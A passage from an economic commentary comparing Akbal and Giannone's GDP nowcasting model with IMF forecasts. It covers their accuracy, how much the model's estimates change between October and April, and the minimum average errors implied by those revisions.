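The comparison with the IMF's forecasts is closer to real use. For countries with only annual GDP, Akbal and Giannone plotted the model's estimates and the IMF's forecasts for 2022 to 2024 against actual growth, and judged the two about equally accurate. That is impressive for a model with no local information, since the IMF's forecasters have trade data, surveys and staff assigned to each country.

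The model's estimates are much less stable, however. From 2018 to 2023, a period that includes the pandemic, its estimate of a developing economy's growth for the same year changed by an average of 3.2 percentage points between October and the following April, compared with 1.2 for the IMF's forecasts. Akbal and Giannone see this as a sign that the model responds to new information. The changes also imply a minimum average error. If two estimates of the same number differ by 3.2 points, the sizes of their errors must add up to at least 3.2, so the model's average error over the two dates was at least 1.6 points. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 0.6 for the IMF.

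Akbal and Giannone suggest adding local indicators next, and point to Danov and colleagues' Kenyan model as an example. A fair test of the global factors would be to run that model with and without them on the same quarters.
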